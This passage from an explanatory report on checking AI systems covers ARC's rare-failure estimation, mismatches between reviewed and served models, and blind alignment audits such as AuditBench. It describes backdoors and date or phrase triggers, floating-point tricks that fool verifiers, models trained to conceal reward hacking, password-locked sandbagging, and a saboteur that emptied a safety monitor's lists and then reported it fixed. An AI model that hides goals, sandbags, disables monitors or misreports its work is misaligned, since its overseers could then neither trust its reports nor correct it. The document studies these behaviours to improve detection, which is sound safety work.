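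Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a trial can take seconds. A large developer could perhaps run three billion short trials. But something has to judge every output, and each new version of the model needs a new set of trials. A failure rate of one in a billion is a reasonable target, since a model that answers a billion requests a day would still fail about once a day.

### When the inputs change

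The limit of 3/n holds only for the population of inputs that the tester sampled from. Suppose a model fails whenever a certain phrase appears, and the phrase appears in one test input in ten billion. Three billion trials would have about a three in four chance of missing it, and the tester's limit of one in a billion would be correct. If the phrase later becomes popular and appears in 1% of requests, the failure rate will be ten million times the limit.

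In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) gives this as the main reason to care about tiny probabilities. His example is a model that looks for signs of the current year in every input and misbehaves only if it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on some newspaper articles to imitate that year, but a capable model might notice other details that don't fit. The trigger could also depend on a function that is quick to compute but practically impossible to reverse, like those used in cryptography. Testers might then know exactly what the trigger was and still be unable to construct an input that activated it.

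Testers can sometimes estimate the rates of rarer failures with importance sampling. They draw inputs from a population in which the failure is more common, then multiply each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the input's probability in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. If an input is a thousand times as likely in the test as in ordinary use, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. This works well only if the testers have some idea of which inputs to favour.

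Hilton and his colleagues compared several methods on transformers with one to four layers and roughly a million parameters. They counted it as a "catastrophe" when the model's top prediction was one particular token, such as "tree". They chose tokens for which this had a probability between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model. Importance sampling, guided by estimates of which input tokens made the chosen output more likely, gave the best results.

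The best method based on internal activations came second, ahead of ordinary sampling. It split each set of final-layer activations into two pieces and recombined every first piece with every second piece, so 100,000 runs could supply ten billion artificial cases. The method assumes that the two pieces vary independently. Hilton hopes that future methods will use much more of the network than the last layer.

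### An explanation for an algorithm to read

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of what knowledge of the internals could add. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions are all true, each has a probability of one in a million, and they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then

10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18)

A tester who didn't know about the three conditions would need about 10^18 samples to see one catastrophe. A tester who did know could estimate how often each condition occurs separately, using about three million samples in total. Three million is on the low side, because a million samples have a 37% chance of including no instance of a one-in-a-million event. Thirty million would give a fairly reliable estimate.

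The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If the second and third are true whenever the first is, the probability of a catastrophe is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Sampling can't establish independence, since even two independent conditions would occur together only once in 10^12 inputs. Butler and Finelli had raised a similar objection to running several separately written programs and assuming that they would fail independently, because experiments could not confirm the assumption at the failure rates that mattered. ARC argues that the evidence for independence should come from the network's structure.

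Such an explanation need not make sense to a person. ARC imagines one written in a formal language, possibly as long as the network's list of parameters and just as incomprehensible. A program would use it to calculate the probability. People would no longer need to divide millions of parts among reviewers, but they would still have to trust the program and define the catastrophe. ARC suggests that other AI systems could classify outputs as catastrophic, but the estimate would then exclude any harm those systems failed to recognise.

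### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is that, given a suitable explanation, an algorithm can always estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as well as sampling can with the same amount of computation. In symbols, M_θ is a network with parameters θ, and its input has two parts, c and x. The conjecture is that every network design has an estimator G, and that every choice of θ has an explanation π, not much longer than θ, such that for any tolerance ε:

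1. G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running the network on 1/ε² inputs.
2. G's error is no worse than the error from sampling that many inputs:

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

3. G is "mechanistic".

E_c and E_x are averages over random values of c and x, and Var_x is the variance as x changes. If ε is 0.01, for example, G has to do as well as 10,000 samples. The input has two parts because otherwise π could contain the answer. G has to work for a randomly chosen c, and π is generally too small to hold the answers for every c.

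ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, it means that G deduces its estimate from the network's structure, without generalising from examples. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's output is 0 on average, and G checks 100 of the 2^n inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1, but a mechanistic G would output 100/2^n, because nothing in the explanation connects the inputs it checked with the rest. Without a formal definition, nobody can prove or refute the whole conjecture, though researchers can still test particular algorithms against sampling.

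Meeting the conjecture's conditions would not be enough to estimate rare failures. If the failure probability p is well below ε², an estimator that always answers zero has a squared error of only p², which satisfies the second condition. ARC hopes that an algorithm able to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives them structure that an explanation can describe. This is a plausible but further assumption.

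Someone also has to find the explanation. If another version of the conjecture is right, a second program could build it during training, roughly doubling the total computation needed.

### Cumulant propagation

In May 2026 ARC reported a success on random networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of a particular network from its weights, without running it. The networks they studied had only MLP layers, with weights drawn at random, and the inputs were random numbers drawn from a bell curve.

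Their method, cumulant propagation, follows a summary of all possible inputs through the network. The summary consists of cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve. The second-order version works like this:

1. Start with the inputs. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and all the covariances are 0.
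2. Apply a layer's weights, W. If μ is the list of averages and Σ the table of variances and covariances, they become Wμ and WΣWᵀ.
3. Apply ReLU. Treat each neuron's total as a bell curve, calculate its new average and variance, and approximate the new covariances.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each hidden layer, then apply the output weights. The resulting averages are the estimate.

Suppose there are two inputs, a and b, and the first layer has two neurons with totals a and 0.6a + 0.8b. Both totals have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.6. After ReLU, each neuron has an average of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. The method approximates the new covariance by multiplying 0.6 by each neuron's chance of being active, so it gets 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, compared with a true value of 0.18.

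Now suppose a neuron in the next layer subtracts the second neuron's activation from the first's and applies ReLU. The method approximates the difference with a bell curve and predicts an average activation of 0.25, but the true average is 0.18. The difference isn't close to a bell curve, partly because it is exactly zero whenever both first-layer neurons are off, which happens about 35% of the time.

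This error is much smaller in wide layers. With 256 neurons in a layer, each total in the next layer combines 256 contributions and is usually much closer to a bell curve. Covariances between different neurons are also typically around 0.06, a size at which the covariance shortcut is off by only about 2%. A neuron's own variance does not shrink this way, so it needs a more exact calculation. When Wu and colleagues also used the shortcut for variances and dropped another correction, the error stopped falling as the networks got wider.

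Higher-order versions also track departures from the bell curve. For a fixed number of layers, tracking cumulants up to order K makes the average squared error fall in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues proved that their best version needs time proportional to only n/ε² when the target error is small enough. The proof covers activation rules that are polynomials, such as squaring, but most of their experiments used ReLU.

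### Results on random networks

On networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best versions of the estimation method beat sampling across computing budgets spanning a factor of ten million. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations. Wu and colleagues checked the estimates against averages from about 17 billion samples.

They then turned the final outputs into rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a rule that gives 1 if a neuron's total is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The method used about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. If a tester ran that many samples and saw no event, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 1 in 1,900 on the event's probability. For events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, the method's typical error was under 30%. It outperformed every method they compared it with until the probability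 fell to about 1 in 57 million.

These figures are averages over randomly drawn networks, and the method gives an estimate, not a sound bound. Worst-case proofs built from an explanation guarantee a limit, though often a very loose one. An estimate of one in a million from cumulant propagation could be far too low for an unusual network, such as one in which someone has deliberately built a rare failure.

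Using less arithmetic doesn't necessarily make the algorithms faster. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that they often take longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

Depth is a more basic problem. Wu and colleagues conjecture that their method's squared error grows like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers and K is the highest order of cumulant tracked. Doubling the depth would then multiply the squared error by eight when K is three, whereas adding layers does not make sampling less accurate. Their best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants.

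ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd then offered $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms, and allowed contestants to use sampling. AIcrowd says on the contest page that ARC's existing methods "break down as the depth grows". In *predicting a network without running*, the contestant jamesrahenry reports that sampling-based entries beat purely analytic ones in the first phase, which used networks with 32 layers of width 256. One team found that the standard analytic method would have come only about fifth even if every approximation in it were replaced by the true value. This account is based on what other contestants chose to publish.

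However, some of the leading methods did more than sample blindly. Some contestants spread their samples very evenly over the possible directions of the input, and some used the weights to work out which neurons were always on or always off, so that they could focus their computation on the others. For networks too deep for ARC's method, combining sampling with analysis of the weights may be more useful than either alone.

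### Very small trained networks

The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that designing good methods of this kind for trained networks is hard "even for tiny models". Cumulant propagation relies on small high-order departures from the bell curve. Training can make a few of these departures very important, for example if a harmful output depended on three particular neurons being active together. A layer of 256 neurons contains about 2.8 million groups of three, so the algorithm would need an explanation that identifies which ones to track.

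In January 2026 ARC released a set of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters as test cases. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate of accuracy from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Much cheaper than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as good as sampling |
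| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None as good as sampling |

In the smallest network, the difference between the two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the two numbers in the list. The values of a₀ and a₁ depend on which neurons are active. The network can order nearly equal numbers reliably only if a₀ and a₁ are the same, but they differ by about one part in 2,048. It therefore gets the order wrong in a thin wedge of cases, about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the total, or 1 in 13,000. ARC worked this out with a few calculations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

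ARC did this by checking each combination of active neurons, but the number of combinations grows too quickly for that to work on the 432-parameter network. ARC's researchers instead worked out roughly what 5 of that network's 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and others track the largest number with a different one left out. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and the errors in these descriptions grow as the neurons get more complicated. The researchers also built a similar network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they still could not estimate the trained network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. They would consider doing so a major breakthrough, and Ergo has about 2.5 billion times as many parameters as that network.

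ARC has also reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. In the August 2026 talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton said it was still surprisingly difficult to match sampling on models with dozens to hundreds of parameters.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director thinks trained networks very likely have explanations of the kind the programme needs, but puts the chance that finding them is practical below 50%. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

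## Is the system that runs the same as the system that was checked?

Proofs, circuit explanations and estimates of rare failures all start from a file of weights. Most users send text to a provider's server and get text back, rather than running that file themselves, and a lot can change in between without changing this interface. Engineers can check for many of these changes, some of them exactly, by comparing the running system with a reference version.

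### From the weights to an answer

There are roughly six places where the served model can come to differ from the reviewed one:

1. **Number format.** Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits, but software may do the arithmetic in 16 or 32, with slightly different results.
2. **Compression.** A provider can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory and time. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values.
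3. **Compiled code.** A compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip, and may merge or reorder them to make them faster.
4. **Batching.** The server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which it adds numbers.
5. **Chips.** Each type of chip needs its own version of the code.
6. **Sampling.** Software turns the model's scores into probabilities, usually discards the least likely tokens, and picks one of the rest at random.

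A small change to a weight can switch a neuron off. The neuron in the first worked example had input weights (0.5, 2, 1) and a constant of −0.5. If the residual stream holds (2, −1, 1.6), the neuron's total is 0.1, so it activates. If compression rounds the third weight from 1 to 0.9, the total is −0.06, so it doesn't activate.

Rounding also happens during the calculation. Computers usually use floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three, so that it stores 1,004 as 1,000. Let a = 4, b = 1,000 and c = −1,000. Then:

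(a + b) + c = 1,000 − 1,000 = 0

a + (b + c) = 4 + 0 = 4

If this sum were one token's score and another token scored 2, the order of addition would determine which token the model chose. Real formats round in binary, but the same thing happens.

### Proofs about a network that nobody runs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that when a verifier assumes exact arithmetic, the claims it certifies can be false in practice. They attacked small image classifiers in three steps:

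1. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just certify that its label would survive small changes.
2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the label.
3. They made tiny random adjustments to that changed picture until the real software gave it a different label.

They tried this on 64 pictures with five standard ways of running the same network, and found counterexamples in 82 of the 320 cases. One method, which is faster but makes larger rounding errors, failed on 32 of the 64 pictures, while another method on the same graphics processor failed on 8.

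Jia and Rinard reject the idea of allowing for rounding errors by proving slightly more than necessary, for example by verifying changes of up to 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. Their reasons are that nobody knows how large the margin must be and that someone who designs the network can make the errors matter much more.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that do this deliberately. They added a neuron to a classifier of handwritten digits that calculates

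2^24 + 1 − 2^24

Researchers added a neuron that computes (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 to an image classifier. The exact answer is 1, but 32-bit arithmetic gives 0 because it rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24. They connected the neuron so that one answer did not affect the classifier and the other made it give wrong labels. With the same weights, the network labelled 98.11% of test pictures correctly in one number format and 0.11% in the other. Another of their networks detected the order in which numbers were added. On one graphics processor setup, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

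Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including beta-CROWN, which is part of alpha-beta-CROWN. All ten missed the backdoor that depended on the number format. They all caught the easiest of the backdoors that depended on the order of addition but missed the hardest, although none of the tested environments triggered that one.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a neuron like this by accident. For a developer checking its own network, the gap probably matters mostly for inputs close to a change of label. It matters much more to someone checking a network from a supplier they don't trust. A proof can cover the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployed software. Szász and colleagues don't provide such a verifier. This approach works best if the software always calculates the same way.

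### Why identical requests get different answers

Language-model servers usually don't give the same output each time they receive the same input. In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported an experiment in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model was set to choose the highest-scoring token every time, with no random sampling, but it produced 80 different answers. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

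Thinking Machines Lab found that a language model can give different results for the same input because the size of the batch varies. With few requests, the software may split a long sum between several cores and then combine the partial sums, while with many it may give each core a whole sum. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, as in the example with a, b and c. Since the batch size depends on how busy the server is, a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using it. People often blamed the chip's many cores, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives exactly the same result.

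The researchers rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that they add in the same order for every batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the first version of the fix. A better attention routine cut this to 42 seconds, about 60% longer than the standard software took. The researchers had not put much effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, built on the fix.

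A different chip or software version can still give a different result. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) instead tries to reduce the rounding errors themselves, by storing weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. Besides rounding, batching can cause differences in mixture-of-experts models. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that each expert may have limited capacity, so the experts that process a token can depend on the other requests in the batch.

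### Three bugs that degraded Claude

Differences between the reviewed and served model can be much more serious than a choice between "Queens" and "New York City". Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on three families of chips, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and all three bugs were in the software and settings used to serve the model:

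- **Requests went to the wrong servers.** From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change to how the company balanced traffic made this worse, and in the worst hour 16% of requests went to the wrong place. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again.
- **Unlikely tokens became likely.** On 25 August, engineers deployed a wrong setting to servers with Google chips. Some English answers then contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.
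- **The likeliest token disappeared.** In late August, a change to the sampling code exposed a bug in the compiler for Google's chips. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

A workaround had been hiding the third bug, the fault in the approximate method. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after noticing that the most probable token sometimes vanished. They later traced this to a mismatch in precision. Some operations ran in 16 bits and others in 32, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. The engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. This exposed the third bug, which was hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether debugging tools were on.

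Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. These missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score barely changes. The bugs also caused different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Users started complaining in early August, but at first this looked like the usual variation in feedback. The complaints became more persistent, so the company began investigating late that month. Engineers then found the third bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and later connected it with complaints about Opus 3. They never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but undid the change there as a precaution.

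Afterwards the company switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. Even someone who perfectly understood Claude's weights could not have predicted any of the three bugs from them.

### Replaying an answer

The simplest check is to compare the cryptographic hash of the provider's file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, with that of the reviewed file. If the hashes match, the weights are identical, because in practice nobody can make a different file with the same hash. But a match doesn't show a remote customer which file produced an answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing: using a smaller model at busy times, compressing the weights, skipping layers, ignoring earlier parts of a conversation, or reusing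 an old answer to a similar question.

Karvonen and colleagues check answers by replaying them on a trusted copy of the model. Many servers sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the highest total. If the checker knows the seed that generated the random numbers, it can add the same ones. Suppose the trusted copy scores "Queens" at 5.0 and "New" at 4.8, and the random numbers are 0.1 and 0.6. The totals are 5.1 and 5.4, so the server should return "New". If it returns "Queens" instead, the gap is 0.3. Rounding could cause one small gap, so the checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with the one for honest servers.

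With honest servers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Detecting 4-bit compression almost perfectly took about 300 tokens, while detecting a subtler kind took 1,000 to 5,000. The team also simulated a sampling bug that affected 1% of tokens. They could detect it from the average gap for Llama 3.1 8B, but in one case with a larger Qwen3 model they had to give more weight to rare, large gaps.

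Running that Qwen3 model in a second widely used program, with the same weights and settings, produced about as large a difference from the reference as the subtler compression did. This suggests that "the same model" has no precise meaning. Karvonen and colleagues leave users to decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

Replaying requires the weights, the full prompt and ideally the seed, so customers can do it for open models but not closed ones. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes a statistical test that needs only samples of answers, but some of those samples must come from the reference weights. For a closed model, customers can only test whether the service has changed over time. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares a provider's one-token answers with those from a service the customer trusts, such as the developer's own. A dishonest provider might recognise the test questions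 and send only those to the real model.

### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can show a customer which weights produced an answer, even if the customer doesn't have the weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves that a model whose weights have published fingerprints produced a particular reply to a particular prompt. The proof also covers the random sampling. The system uses only whole-number arithmetic, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 4,096 tokens, a proof took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6 cents. Checking it took 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation they covered.

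The whole-number version is a slightly different model, so a review of the 16-bit original doesn't automatically apply to it. On a sample of Wikipedia text, the two models' most likely next token matched at only 86.3% of positions. But if reviewers examined the whole-number version from the start, the verifier, reviewer and server could all use exactly the same function. Jia and Rinard had suggested something similar for small networks, and it seems the cleanest way to close the gap they found.

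Solberg's proofs also reveal a little about the weights, so about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that Solberg describes, hides the weights and works on a model with about 400 billion parameters. But by default, each of its proofs checks only one token, and it doesn't check random sampling.

Song proposes keeping the ordinary floating-point software and proving only a random sample of its steps, each to within a rounding tolerance. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random checks all miss it is about 1 in 4 × 10^31. But at the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would require about 6.6 times as many checks. The method also isn't guaranteed to catch a change of a few words, and one missing "not" can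 reverse the meaning of an answer.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that also trades a complete check for a faster one. The server takes about 6 milliseconds to commit to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals the activations along one path through the network. An older system that proves the entire calculation took 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model.

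Systems that use tools need further checks. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proofs cover only the transformer's calculation, so a dishonest provider could invent the result of a web search and let the genuine model respond to it.

A running model can match the reviewed model exactly and still be unsafe. If the reviewed model had learned in training to reveal passwords whenever a certain phrase appeared, the fingerprint would still match, all 1,000 repeated answers would still be identical, and a valid proof would still show that the reviewed model had produced the answer containing the password.

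## What do auditors find when they do not know what is hidden in a model?

An auditor who suspects that a model reveals passwords can test for that. Usually the auditor has no such clue, and if the search finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the model has no flaw or the auditor missed it. Researchers measure auditors' skill with blind audits, also called auditing games. One team trains a flaw into a model, and another tries to find it without being told what it is. The first team knows what it planted, so it can check the auditors' findings.

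In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this objective, then had four teams audit it blind. Reward hacking means getting high scores from whatever grades the model during training, whether or not people want the behaviour. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a later audit of this kind, whose target was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. One hidden motivation gave the model dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. An auditor could easily notice the chocolate without working out the motivation behind the habits.

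People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answer, so a game with four teams gives only four results. An AI agent can repeat the game because it can start each run without knowing the answer. One of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours.

### AuditBench

AuditBench is a much larger test, with 56 models made by further training Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in certain circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. Another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. Another responds to impossible programming problems with code that just outputs the answers the tests expect,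 and presents this as a full solution.

Sheshadri and colleagues made four models for each behaviour by planting it in two ways and combining each with two kinds of concealment training. One way was to train the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other was to train it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which a fictional model, PRISM-4, showed the behaviour, and later tell the model that it was PRISM-4. They report that before the concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations to about 9%. The weaker concealment training taught the models to imitate replies with the confessions edited out. The stronger kind also penalised the original confessions.

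The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged that any of the ten was right. The agent made 16 attempts on every model with each set of tools. These are some of the results:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that succeeded |
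|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper (the target continues raw text, outside any conversation) | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper (the target writes the user's next message) | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper (the target continues a reply that the helper has begun) | 51.6% |
| Any one of those three without the helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Honesty steering (a change to the activations, meant to make the target more honest) | 22.3% |

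The helper is another language model, which writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and collects the target's responses. User sampling with a helper worked well on the model that favours Anthropic's researchers. When this model wrote the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, presumably because it had learned about such users in training. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. When the model had the weaker concealment training, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

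The highest success rate, 58.0%, averages very different results. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs on document-trained models, which implies an average of about 31% on demonstration-trained ones. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour probably tends to write similar documents when it continues raw text.

The agent also tried five white-box tools, including sparse autoencoders and honesty steering. On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9%. On demonstration-trained models with the same concealment training, the success rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger concealment training, white-box tools made the agent slightly less successful. The hardest models were demonstration-trained with the stronger concealment training. The agent succeeded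 in 22.2% of runs on these models, averaged over all the tools, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a newer add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. The add-on outperformed all the black-box and white-box tools in the comparison.

### Why evidence may not help the auditor

Sheshadri and colleagues also looked at what each tool revealed without the agent. Tools that produced good evidence often failed to improve the audit, partly because the agent hardly used them. The agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. The helper made such a difference because it did this work for the agent.

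A tool can also distract the agent. Petri is an automated auditing system in which one language model invents situations, the target responds, and another model scores the result. When AuditBench's agent read summaries of Petri's findings, it questioned the target about a third as often. In half of those runs, it used its questions to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. It got better at identifying models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but worse at identifying models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, down from 60). Honesty steering caused a different problem by often making models admit to faults they didn't have.

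The hardest part of an audit seems to be thinking of the right explanation. For the model that fakes solutions to programming problems, a sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems. Anyone who knew the answer would see the connection, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. The agent did better with a model that was biased against AI regulation. Features about governance and regulation helped it find the bias in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone, though it found the bias in 15 using text completion with a helper. So a revealing feature that researchers find after learning what is wrong with a model is only weak evidence that an auditor would have found the flaw.

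### Audits that include clean models

All of AuditBench's models have a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't show how often an auditor would raise a false alarm. The agent always makes ten guesses, so even a successful run may include nine wrong ones. Confessions can also be false. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) reports that a model with no planted behaviour, when pressed to name its goal, often made one up, such as keeping users engaged or promoting its developer.

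In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included clean models in a blind audit at Anthropic. They made three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sometimes sabotaged Anthropic's own work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two that were benign. Petri generated about 2,100 test conversations, and Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to reach a verdict. He classified all five correctly. In one conversation, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It stopped the crashes by emptying the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

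The automated system alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had flagged nearly all the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of conversations. The benign models were also more erratic than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells, so the saboteurs' averages didn't stand out. Bowman found most of the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. The result is encouraging about models that don't try to hide, since Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to avoid detection.

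*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), published by the UK AI Security Institute in December 2025, describes a harder test. Sandbagging models deliberately do badly on tests of ability, which developers use to decide what precautions a model needs. A red team made two sandbagging models, which performed worse unless a password appeared in the prompt, and three benign decoys. It could also give any of the models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers. They could question the models, read their test answers and use probes, simple classifiers used to look for signs of deception in the activations.

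The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbaggers and flagged all three decoys. The red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a model that really was weaker, so their mistakes looked natural. A probe pointed to one sandbagger, but habits like the double negatives also triggered it, and the blue team couldn't tell when to trust it. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, the same number they would have got right by flagging all five.

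The exercise did produce a promising way to remove sandbagging. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. This was less useful for detection, because it sometimes improved the benign models too. But a developer who only wants to measure a model's capabilities could train it this way without first finding out whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of goals of their own. They also say that one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

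### How the auditor's briefing changes the result

An automated auditor's findings also depend on what people give it to read beforehand. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) used Petri to test two ordinary models, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on coding work. One behaviour it measured was reward hacking, which here meant using an unintended workaround for an impossible task. A panel of other models scored it from 1 to 10.

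Some auditors received a real codebase for inspiration, and others received records of how the target had behaved on a related benchmark. When one copy of Grok 4.5 audited another, the average score was 4.8 with no extra material, 1.3 with the codebase and 9.1 with the records. The same model could therefore look nearly clean or badly flawed, depending on the material the auditor received.

The records raised the reward-hacking score for all four pairings of auditor and target, but probably not because the auditors learned much about the particular model. A short abstract describing the benchmark, with no records, produced most of the same rise, so the auditors may have just picked up ideas for setting impossible tasks. The rise disappeared when Slater and colleagues used instructions that described reward hacking differently. Neither the records nor the abstract had a consistent effect for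 the other two behaviours, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests.

It is less clear why the codebase lowered the scores. It may have limited the range of tests the auditor came up with, in which case the lower scores would be a sign of a worse audit. Or it may have made the tasks more realistic, so that the target behaved better, and the lower scores would then be a better guide to real use.

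### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden flaw. An auditor finds 58% of such flaws, the best rate in the table, and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a flaw, and the auditor finds 58 and misses 42. The 900 clean models also pass, so the chance that a model which passes has a flaw is

42 / (42 + 900) = 4.5%

A clean audit therefore cuts the risk by a little more than half. At the 22.2% success rate for AuditBench's hardest models, the risk would fall only to 8.0%. To bring it below 1%, the auditor would have to find about 91% of flaws. The result depends just as much on the starting estimate of risk, which the audit doesn't provide. If the chance of a flaw were 50% at the start, it would still be 30% after a clean audit at the 58% success rate.

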